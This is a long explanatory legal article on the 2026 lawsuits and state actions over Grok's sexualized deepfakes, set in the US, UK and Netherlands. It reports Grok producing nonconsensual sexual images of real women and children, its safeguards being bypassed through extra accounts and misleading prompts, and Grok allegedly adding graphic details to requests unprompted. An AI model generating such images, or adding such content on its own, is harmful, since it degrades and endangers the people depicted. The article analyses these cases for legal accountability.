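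By late August, xAI had also sued the Bentonville photographer, arguing that he is responsible for the images (Schonauer, 2026, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*). One family had already sued xAI over his pictures, and the company might want him to pay that claim.

### Can xAI make a user pay what it owes a victim?

xAI's terms contain an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. It applies to claims and legal costs "arising out of or in any way related to" the person's use of the service, including claims over privacy.

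If the clause works as xAI wants and a court orders the company to pay a victim $50,000 for its share of the blame, xAI could demand that $50,000 plus its legal fees from the user. This would be in addition to anything he owes the victim.

xAI may not get that far. If Texas law governs the contract, a company can pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the contract says so specifically and the user had fair notice of it. The passage that xAI quotes in its complaint is very broad, but it doesn't mention xAI's negligence. A user could therefore answer that he never promised to pay for xAI's own mistakes, which are what the victims are suing over.

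*Skaggs* could also hurt xAI here. If Grok's sign-up page didn't give an ordinary user enough notice of the Texas-courts clause, a user whom xAI sues can argue the same about the indemnity. O'Connor doesn't have to follow Freeman, but he would have to consider the same gray text if the user signed up on the same page.

The user may also not have enough money to pay both xAI and the victim. If he has $100,000 and owes the victim more than that, any money xAI takes from him reduces what she can collect. The victims' lawyers might ask xAI to let their clients be paid first, but nothing suggests that the company has offered to do so.

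xAI may have brought the suits mainly for reasons other than money. They support its account that criminals misused a lawful product, and they may deter some users. They could also produce an early ruling in Texas that the user was responsible. A jailed defendant may not respond, in which case xAI could win by default. Such a judgment would not bind the victims, who are not parties to those cases, but xAI could still cite it in public.

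The suits also carry a risk for xAI. In its July complaint, xAI says the user "manipulated Grok to create CSAM." A company's statements in one case can be evidence against it in another, so victims can quote this line when xAI disputes that Grok created illegal images. They can also point out that the safeguards failed against a man who, according to xAI, used little more than extra accounts and misleading prompts.

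Techdirt has criticized the July suit, even though it has long argued that the law should hold users responsible instead of platforms. It objects that xAI left out its own role, including Musk's public enjoyment of a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. It also worries that xAI's reasoning would let the company sue anyone who breaks any of its terms, even if they committed no crime. In July it saw no sign that this user's victims had sued xAI, so it was unclear what there was to indemnify.

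The last objection is weaker in the photographer's case, because the alleged victims have sued. A company may also properly sue a customer who used its product to abuse children. But the company and the customer can both be at fault, and winning against the customer wouldn't show that xAI had taken reasonable care.

### Where the cases stood in early December 2026

No court is known to have ruled on whether xAI is liable to any of these victims. The table gives the latest reported step in each case.

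| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| January class action | Northern California | September 28: Pitts refused to pause or transfer it |
| Tennessee teenagers and Jane Does 4 and 5 | Northern California | July: amended complaint added Stability AI |
| August plaintiff | Northern California | August 26: complaint filed |
| Al-Khatahtbeh | Northern California | November 18: complaint filed |
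| St. Clair against xAI | New York, ordered to Texas | July: judge refused to delay the transfer |
| xAI against St. Clair | Northern Texas | August: xAI opposed dismissal |
| Arkansas families | Arkansas | August: fourth suit announced |
| xAI against the user it sued in July | Northern Texas | July 14: complaint filed |
| xAI against the Bentonville photographer | Not reported | August: suit reported |

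## What can states do that victims cannot?

A state can sue xAI even though it does not appear in the images, has not lost money and has not accepted X's terms of service. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Minnesota has gone further by banning nudification tools, and xAI is challenging the ban in federal court.

Victims have spent much of the year arguing about which court should hear their cases, but the states should have less trouble. X's forum-selection clause binds people who accepted it, and the states aren't suing as X users. xAI moved St. Clair's case from state to federal court on the day she filed it. A company usually does that by showing the two sides are citizens of different states, but that option isn't available against a state, because US law doesn't count a state as a citizen. Unless the companies find another route to federal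 court, judges in Richmond and Portland will hear these cases.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon are the first US states to sue over Grok's sexual images, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both complaints name SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to be called xAI. Both states have hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

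The states accuse the companies of telling people that X and Grok were safe when both lacked basic safeguards. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, thinks the motive was money. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that he alleges xAI removed standard safeguards to bring "its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Virginia's complaint also criticizes X's decision in January to limit image-making to paying users, alleging that "it simply made that generation profitable."

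Oregon relies partly on the companies' written policies. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's rules also prohibited it, Silverman reported. The companies can answer that banning something doesn't guarantee it will never happen. Courts also tend to treat broad slogans as too vague to deceive anyone. Oregon's best reply is probably that people who read about a zero-tolerance policy expect the company to make a serious effort to enforce it.

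X's January 14 announcement that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing is easier to test because it was specific. Virginia calls X's statements about the change "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make such pictures in the separate app and on the website. The announcement may have been largely true if read literally, since AI Forensics and The New York Times both found that the account had mostly stopped making them. But consumer protection laws generally also cover accurate but misleading statements, and Virginia can argue that many readers would have thought Grok had stopped undressing people in the app and on the website too.

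The states also say that xAI advertised Grok as permissive, which seems to conflict with their claim that xAI promised strong protection. Virginia quotes early marketing that said Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." xAI can argue that nobody who saw this, or the advertising for spicy mode, expected a strict chatbot. The states can reply that a company may offer nude pictures of imaginary adults and still promise to protect real people.

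Virginia also accuses the companies of deliberately concealing risks. Some of its evidence comes from the same lenient system prompt that the Tennessee teenagers cite. xAI had published that prompt, so it can argue that it hid nothing, although few X users would have looked for the prompt.

People could be misled without using Grok. Oregon cites SpaceX filings that put the monthly users of X and Grok at about 550 million, of whom about 117 million had used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five used X without its AI, but strangers could still have Grok edit their photos. According to Popular AI, both states argue that the companies' assurances affected what people could reasonably expect when they posted pictures on X.

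### What evidence do the states have?

Rankin reported that both suits draw heavily on investigations by journalists. News stories are enough to start a case, but the states will need witnesses and internal documents to win. Attorneys general can demand documents from a company before they sue, while victims normally have to wait until their case has survived a motion to dismiss.

Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from testing Grok shortly before the state filed its suit, according to Popular AI. Oregon's complaint cites tests and investigations after the January announcement that found Grok could still produce sexualized images in some circumstances. A few failures wouldn't disprove xAI's claim that it designed its protections to refuse any request for explicit images of real people, but they would make it harder for the company to tell the public that the protections work.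 Tests from the autumn can't show how Grok behaved in January, when the promises at issue were new.

Oregon also cites a rise in the companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC as evidence of poor safeguards. Together, xAI and X Corp. sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because more reports can mean that a company is catching more, and X Corp. also has to report ordinary uploads that have nothing to do with Grok. In its July lawsuit against a user, xAI put its own total for 2026 at 73,604 reports. That is about 30,000 fewer than the increase from December to January, so if both counts are right, X Corp. must account for at least about 30,000 of the additional reports. Some of X Corp.'s reports may still have concerned Grok's pictures on X.

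A second set of figures, on xAI's reports to NCMEC, is more damaging. Oregon alleges that xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports since the beginning of 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. The company tells the public that it notifies law enforcement when people try to make abuse material. If nine in ten of its reports were unusable at first, Oregon can argue that this statement misled the public about how much protection the reports provided.

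The company made another promise on the day the states sued, saying that its classifiers, software that separates acceptable material from forbidden material, "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after." This is much more precise than "zero tolerance". If the states obtained records showing that some pictures had skipped either check, they could add this promise to the statements they allege are false.

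### Why sue over the company's promises?

Victims face the argument that Grok's users created the pictures, which could protect the companies under Section 230. A claim that a company made false promises may avoid that dispute because the company wrote its own policies and announcements. Virginia can argue that X misdescribed its safeguards, regardless of who made the pictures that got past them.

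The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2009, in a case from Oregon. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photos. She said a Yahoo executive promised to have them removed, but that nothing happened for about two months. The court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had been careless about removing the profiles, because removal is a publisher's job. The law did not block her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to her. In 2024 the same court let users sue Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, over its promise to unmask and ban bullies, but rejected their claims that the app's design was dangerous.

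Those rulings are encouraging for the states but don't decide their cases. State courts in Virginia and Oregon don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Yahoo's and Yolo's promises were also fairly specific, and the court warned in Barnes's case that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough. The January 14 announcement is much closer to those promises than a zero-tolerance policy is.

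Barnes's case is less encouraging for Al-Khatahtbeh, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a negligent undertaking claim against Yahoo, and one of Al-Khatahtbeh's claims is of the same kind. She can distinguish her case by showing that the pictures were the companies' own content.

Suing over the company's promises also makes it less useful for the company to blame its users. By late November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits against people it accused of misusing Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). A user's crime may explain who made a picture, but it is hardly a defense for a company that said it would prevent such misuse. The company can still argue that it tried in good faith and never promised complete success.

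The drawback is that a company can comply with a ruling against false promises by changing what it promises. If xAI announced that Grok sometimes undresses real people in images, it would deceive fewer people, but strangers could still use Grok to humiliate women.

Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. If it wins on that point, a warning label would not be enough. But the claim looks harder to prove. The examples of unconscionable conduct in Oregon's law mostly involve a business exploiting its own customers, such as by taking advantage of their ignorance, and many of Grok's victims weren't its customers. The claim also concerns how Grok works and what it produces, so it raises the Section 230 dispute that the rest of the suit may avoid. Oregon's other claim, that the companies failed to disclose known defects when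 people received the product, is closer to an ordinary consumer case.

### Penalties, and what victims would get

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| What the companies allegedly did | Misdescribed their safeguards and how well they enforced them; concealed risks | Misdescribed Grok's safety; did not disclose known defects; offered it without adequate safeguards |
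| Maximum penalty for each willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies | Court order, restitution for consumers, return of gains | Permanent court order, return of gains |

The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a court found that the companies had willfully made 20 false statements. If each statement counted once, the maximum would be $50,000 in Virginia and $500,000 in Oregon, amounts too small to matter much to SpaceX. If each statement counted once for every consumer who saw it, and 10,000 consumers in each state saw all 20, the maximum would be $500 million in Virginia and $5 billion in Oregon. Judges have a lot of discretion over penalties and rarely award the maximum.

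Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic as a separate violation. That wording doesn't obviously settle whether a statement that many people read counts as one violation or many. Virginia has left the number of violations for trial.

None of the penalties would go to the women and children in the pictures. Virginia's request for restitution could get money to individuals, but restitution usually returns what consumers paid. Someone who bought a Grok subscription because of a false promise might get a refund, but a woman whose fake nude image that subscriber made may have paid xAI nothing. Making the company give up its profits also wouldn't by itself compensate the people it injured.

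Many victims couldn't use these laws themselves. Virginia lets private individuals sue under its act only if the violation caused them a loss, and Oregon requires a loss of money or property. A woman who was frightened and humiliated may not have lost either. The attorneys general can sue without identifying anyone who suffered such a loss.

A state's suit can help victims indirectly. It could make internal documents public, and a court order could improve Grok's safeguards for everyone, including people who could never afford a lawyer. In Oregon, a final judgment for the state, but not a settlement, also counts as initial evidence of the violation when consumers sue under the same act. Since companies often settle with attorneys general without admitting anything, victims may get new safeguards but no finding they can use in their own lawsuits.

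### Baltimore, California and the joint letter

Baltimore used consumer law eight months before the states did. It sued xAI on March 24, alleging that the company had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The city's lawyers described Baltimore as the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes. The complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), also names SpaceX and asks for civil penalties and a court order under Baltimore's consumer protection ordinance. A city can only enforce its own rules, so even a complete victory might bring changes only for Baltimore's residents, although xAI could find it simpler to change Grok everywhere.

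Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14, the same day as X's announcement. California had not sued when Virginia and Oregon did, but it may have stronger legal tools than either state. Its public prosecutors can seek penalties under the state's deepfake law, which covers the images themselves and doesn't require anyone to have been misled.

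Attorneys general from 35 states and territories, counting the District of Columbia, also wrote to xAI together. They included Republicans, such as those of Utah, Idaho and Kansas, and the Democrats who later sued. Their demands included that xAI remove the images it had already produced, act against the users responsible, and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia.

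The last of these demands would work much like a rule against editing other users' photos without their permission. Neither would cover strangers who save a photo and upload it themselves.

The letter had no legal force. Virginia and Oregon both signed it and later sued, which suggests that they weren't satisfied with xAI's response. The letter may help them show in court that xAI knew about the problem, at least from the date it arrived.

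### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota, which also signed the letter, passed a new law that bans the tools themselves, so the state doesn't have to prove that a company lied about them. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, and allows penalties of up to $500,000.

The version legislators debated in 2025 set a maximum penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 200 forbidden edits could cost a company up to $100 million. It applied to anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or program that let users nudify pictures of identifiable people, and it also let the person in the picture sue. Wording like this is much more dangerous for xAI than California's special rules for deepfake pornography services, because it would apply even though most people use Grok for other things. California's rules cover only services whose primary purpose is making such pictures.

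Since 2023, Minnesota has let people sue someone who spreads an intimate deepfake of them. That does little for a victim who can't identify the person responsible, or who finds the picture after thousands of people have copied it. A ban on the tool is meant to prevent the picture from being made.

xAI asked a federal court to block the ban, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and conflicted with Section 230. The US Justice Department supported the challenge. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the department to create a task force to fight state AI laws, so its involvement was in line with federal policy. Its opinion doesn't bind the judges.

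### Does free speech protect nudified pictures?

Pictures count as speech, and US courts are suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. A state normally has to show that such a law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Protecting people from sexual humiliation is probably a compelling purpose, so Minnesota will have a harder time showing that it needed to ban the tool.

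States can ban sexually explicit images of real, identifiable children, even when software made them, so xAI's free-speech argument mainly concerns adults. Minnesota can cite a 2020 case in which its supreme court applied the strictest free-speech test and still upheld a ban on sharing intimate images without consent. But that law covered people who shared real images of private moments. A fake reveals nothing private about a woman's body, and the user who generates it may never show it to anyone.

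xAI could say that Minnesota should punish the people who share such pictures and require websites to remove them, because both measures would restrict less speech. Minnesota's answer is that these measures come too late. Grok's account posted its pictures within moments of a request, and a victim can't recall the copies that other people have saved. That answer is very convincing for public replies on X, but less so for pictures that stay on the user's phone.

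A court may also decide that a law restricts too much if it stops people who aren't hurting anyone, such as a woman who wants a nude version of her own photo or an adult performer who makes such images for subscribers. But an exception for consent would require a company to check whether users had permission, which is difficult to do reliably.

Minnesota could also argue that it is regulating conduct rather than speech, because its law covers a service and what the service does to people. Courts accept such arguments when a law would apply in the same way whatever the product expressed. It is hard to say that of Minnesota's law, which applies only when a picture shows somebody undressed.

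Even if xAI is right about some pictures, it may not be able to get the whole law struck down. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that anyone who challenges an entire law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A ban that applies to fake nudes of schoolgirls has many legitimate uses. A judge could leave the ban in place and let companies challenge particular penalties later.

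The Section 230 argument raises the same dispute as the victims' cases, because it works only if the pictures are somebody else's content. xAI can say that its users created the pictures and still claim free-speech protection for them, because it can defend its customers' right to speak as well as its own.

Free speech could also come up in the victims' suits, because the First Amendment limits the damages a court can award for expression. But one woman's claim over one false picture of her is much narrower than a ban, and courts have long awarded damages for defamation. The free speech argument is weakest against Virginia and Oregon's claims about promises, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The argument could become important if either state wins and asks the judge to dictate which pictures Grok may make.

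### From refusal to pause

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law on September 4. A company that wants a court to block something before trial must show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause it harm that money couldn't repair. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, applies a stricter test to orders that would stop a state law than to orders that would stop a private company. Frank's refusal left the law in force but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

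The appeals court later paused the law. That may be a good sign for xAI, because judges base such a decision partly on who is likely to win, but sometimes they order a pause only to give themselves time to read the arguments. While the pause lasts, Minnesota can't enforce the ban, and the ban gives companies no immediate reason to change their products. Victims there can still use other laws.

If the Eighth Circuit eventually rules for xAI, judges in California, where most of the victims' cases are, won't have to follow the ruling. How much it would help xAI there depends on the court's reasoning. A ruling that Minnesota's ban covered too many harmless pictures would have little bearing on a suit over one woman's photo, but a ruling that Section 230 protects Grok's edits would support the company's defense in almost every case.

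## How are courts outside the United States treating the question?

Section 230 is a US law, so xAI can't rely on it when a victim sues in London or Amsterdam. Plaintiffs in both cities have sued over Grok's sexual images, largely under data protection law, which regulates what organizations do with information about people. In March 2026, a Dutch judge banned Grok from generating fake undressed images of people who live in the Netherlands. In the British case, which has moved more slowly, a Member of Parliament is also asking for money.

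### What Grok made of Jess Asato

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, had campaigned for a year and a half for a ban on nudification apps. On January 6 she condemned using AI to undress women as a form of sexual assault, meant "to degrade and humiliate" them, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). About five days later, X users began asking Grok to undress her in pictures.

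Some of the pictures showed Asato in a bikini, with exaggerated breasts. Others showed her with a swastika, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). In a video based on one of her television interviews, men surround her, chloroform her and lift her skirt. Asato says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer contacted the company.

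She sued X.AI LLC in the High Court on June 3 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Neither claim requires nudity, so a British woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini could sue on the same grounds, though she would probably have no claim under California's deepfake law or the 2022 federal law.

X has restricted Grok since January, but Asato says that doesn't undo the harm. In ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), she compares the restrictions to recalling a faulty car, which doesn't help the people it has already hurt.

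### How a photo becomes personal data

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable living person. A photo of Asato qualifies because people can recognize her. The law covers almost anything a company's computers do with such data, including altering and publishing it.

Suppose a user replies to a photo of a woman with "put her in a bikini", and Grok takes in the photo, generates a new picture with her face and publishes it. xAI needs a lawful basis for each of these steps, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh. Posting a photo online is not consent to every later use of it.

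The new picture can be personal data even though it is false. The law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and that right would make little sense if personal data had to be true. The definition of personal data is also wider than the definition in the 2022 US law on intimate images, because Asato only has to show that the picture relates to her, not that the body in it is hers.

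JURIST lists five articles of the UK GDPR that she says xAI broke. The last column is an interpretation, because the published accounts don't match each article to particular facts.

| Article | What it requires | Likely complaint about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lawful, fair, transparent and accurate use of data | It turned her photo into degrading false pictures |
| 6 | A lawful basis | She never agreed, and her interests outweigh xAI's |
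| 9 | Extra protection for sensitive data, such as data about sex life or political opinions | The pictures were sexual, and some included political symbols |
| 21 | Respect for a person's objection | She had objected publicly by January 12 |
| 25 | Data protection built into the design | xAI gave Grok lenient instructions and weak filters |

The claim under Article 9 is less certain than the others, since xAI can argue that an invented scene contains no data about her actual sex life. *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, helps her. Somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a woman as offering sexual services, and the court treated the advertisement as sensitive data even though it was untrue. British judges don't have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, but they can take them into account.

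### Who decides, the user or xAI?

Most duties under the law fall on the controller, meaning whoever, "alone or jointly with others", determines the purposes and means of using the data. Asato says xAI is the controller for the way it designed, trained and instructed Grok, and for the pictures it published. The company responds that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

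This resembles the argument over Section 230, and the word "jointly" could matter as much here as "in part" does there. The user chose to depict Asato in a bikini, but xAI had decided which requests Grok would refuse and that Grok would post its answers publicly, so a judge could find that both were controllers. In 2014 the EU's highest court held that Google was the controller for its search results even though other people had written the pages. That decision still carries weight in Britain because it predates Brexit.

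xAI's argument is weaker for anything that Grok added itself. Asato's filing says the video included details that no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing. In November she went further and said the company admits that it rewrote users' requests "to add its own graphic details." That is her description of xAI's defense, and the company may describe the process differently. If she is right, xAI's own system wrote part of the instructions.

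Asato's lawyers also cite Grok's standing instructions. According to GDN Online, one read, "There are no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes." xAI can point to another, which told Grok not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". It can also argue that the first instruction covered fiction, not real politicians. Asato can reply that Grok was unlikely to apply that distinction when a user gave it a real woman's photo.

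If xAI and a user are both controllers and both at fault for the same processing, the UK GDPR makes each liable to the victim for all of her damage. If a court valued her distress at £40,000, she could collect the full amount from xAI, which could then try to recover a share from the user. A victim suing for negligence in California would have to collect the user's share of damages for distress from the user.

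The UK GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal reasons. The exemption might cover a man who makes pictures in the app and keeps them to himself, but it would not protect the company whose servers made them.

### Can an obvious fake invade someone's privacy?

In its written defense, dated October 29, xAI said it had removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. It argued that reasonable people would recognize the others as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and that Asato therefore could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. She must prove that expectation first in a claim for misuse of private information. If she does, the judge weighs her privacy against freedom of expression.

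The argument has some force for the picture with the quintuplets, which reveals nothing about her life and which xAI could call crude political satire. It is much less convincing for a realistic picture of her in a bikini. The Court of Appeal held in 2006 that the test is whether information is private, not whether it is true, but that case concerned a book about a singer's private life, and the judges weren't considering fabricated pictures.

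Lucie Audibert, one of Asato's solicitors, told Computer Weekly (*Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case*, 2026) that the argument would probably be about whether a deepfake is an image of the victim. In her view, a picture made to look exactly like someone to degrade her misuses her private information.

The data protection claim seems stronger because it doesn't depend on an expectation of privacy. Even an obviously fake picture can use Asato's face without a lawful basis. Her damages might be lower if the picture is obviously fake, but a picture can humiliate someone even when nobody believes it. English courts have not yet tested how either area of law applies to the output of generative AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026).

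### An order for permanent safeguards

Asato published the details of her claim on July 28. She is seeking damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop using her data for training, and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can't make images of her. xAI says she is not entitled to the order.

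Protecting just one person in this way is hard. A filter for her name would miss a request that contained only a photo. A system that recognized her face would also have to check the faces in everyone else's photos, which raises its own data protection problems. xAI could avoid these problems by having Grok refuse to sexualize any real person, which would also protect other people.

"Permanent" may also be too much to ask, since no filter catches everything. A judge who agreed with Asato might instead order xAI to take specific precautions, or all reasonable ones.

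The UK GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but sets no fixed sums. In 2023 the High Court awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her naked and put the images on a pornography site. Those images were real, and the award covered serious psychological harm, so the amount is only a rough guide to what a Grok victim might receive.

Asato hopes other victims will join her, and Slaughter and May reported signs that similar claims were on the way. But British law makes it difficult to sue on behalf of a large group. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a data protection claim against Google brought for millions of iPhone users, because the claimant sought damages for all of them without proving what each had suffered. Other victims will probably have to join her claim by name or sue separately.

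Victims can't sue under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, because, as Audibert pointed out, it gives them no private right to redress. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but victims would receive none of that money.

By late November the case had no reported ruling on liability and no trial date. If it continues, xAI will normally have to disclose relevant documents. These could include records of how Grok rewrote the requests, which would help settle who decided what the pictures showed.

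### The Dutch ban

A court in the Netherlands has already ordered xAI to stop. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company, which runs the network in Europe. The judge ruled on March 26, only two weeks after the hearing, because Offlimits had asked for urgent, provisional relief.

xAI and X said they shared the foundation's aims and had already fixed the problem. Their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images. But on March 9 Offlimits uploaded a photo of a man and got Grok to make a video of him slowly undressing, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Grok had not checked whether he agreed.

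The judge said the denial and the test happened on the same day, although the judgment's list of facts dates the denial to March 6. The difference hardly matters, because the video showed that the safeguards had failed at least once since January. The judge also noticed that the companies called it impossible to make child abuse material with Grok while saying nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

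The companies argued that responsibility lay with the users who wrote the requests. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the judge rejected this because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. This reasoning is useful to Asato because the British rules on controllers are nearly the same. But the judge was deciding who had to prevent future images and did not rule on who owed money for past ones.

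The judge also accepted that xAI was a controller, relying on xAI's privacy policy, which describes the company as the controller for people living in the Netherlands. A British judge might want more evidence, because companies usually write privacy policies for their users, and many of the people in Grok's pictures have never used it.

The order has several parts:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent.
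- xAI may not make or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- X's Irish company may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban. For X Corp., this applies only to the ban on undressing people.
- The companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) gives a cap of €10 million, which a company would reach after 100 days. If the cap applies to each of the three companies separately, the combined maximum is €30 million. Either sum is small for a group of SpaceX's size.

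Offlimits (2026), which gives the winning side's interpretation, says the ban effectively applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the people in the photos live. The order wouldn't stop a man in Texas from making a fake nude of his Texan neighbor, but it would cover one he made of a woman in Utrecht. Since xAI can't tell from a face where someone lives, the safest way to comply is to block such edits everywhere.

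The foundation could sue without naming any victims, so they avoided the dispute over pseudonyms that the California plaintiffs faced. But it didn't ask for damages, so the victims received no money from the ruling. Victims in the EU can claim compensation under the GDPR, though they would have to bring a separate case and prove their harm. It isn't clear whether xAI appealed the order or has had to pay any penalties.

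### Can these courts make a US company pay?

xAI could have argued that a London court had no power over a company in the United States. The UK GDPR does reach foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, as xAI does with Grok. A defendant also has to object to the court's jurisdiction early, and xAI has instead filed a defense on the substance of the claim. It has probably lost the chance to raise that objection.

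Collecting the money could be harder. No treaty requires US courts to enforce British judgments, although they often enforce ordinary awards of money. The SPEECH Act could be the most important exception. Congress passed it in 2010 to protect Americans from foreign libel judgments, but it also covers similar claims about false speech, including claims that the speech caused emotional distress or showed someone in a false light. A US court can't enforce such a judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230.

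If Asato won and xAI refused to pay, the company could raise Section 230 when she tried to collect in the United States. She could answer that she had sued over the use of her data, not over false speech. But xAI's description of the images as fictitious would help it argue that the SPEECH Act applies.

Her proposed order would be even harder to enforce in the United States, because courts there are less willing to enforce foreign orders than foreign awards of money. A British judge could fine xAI for contempt and seize its property in Britain. The Dutch order is easier to enforce against X's Irish company, since EU countries generally enforce one another's civil judgments.
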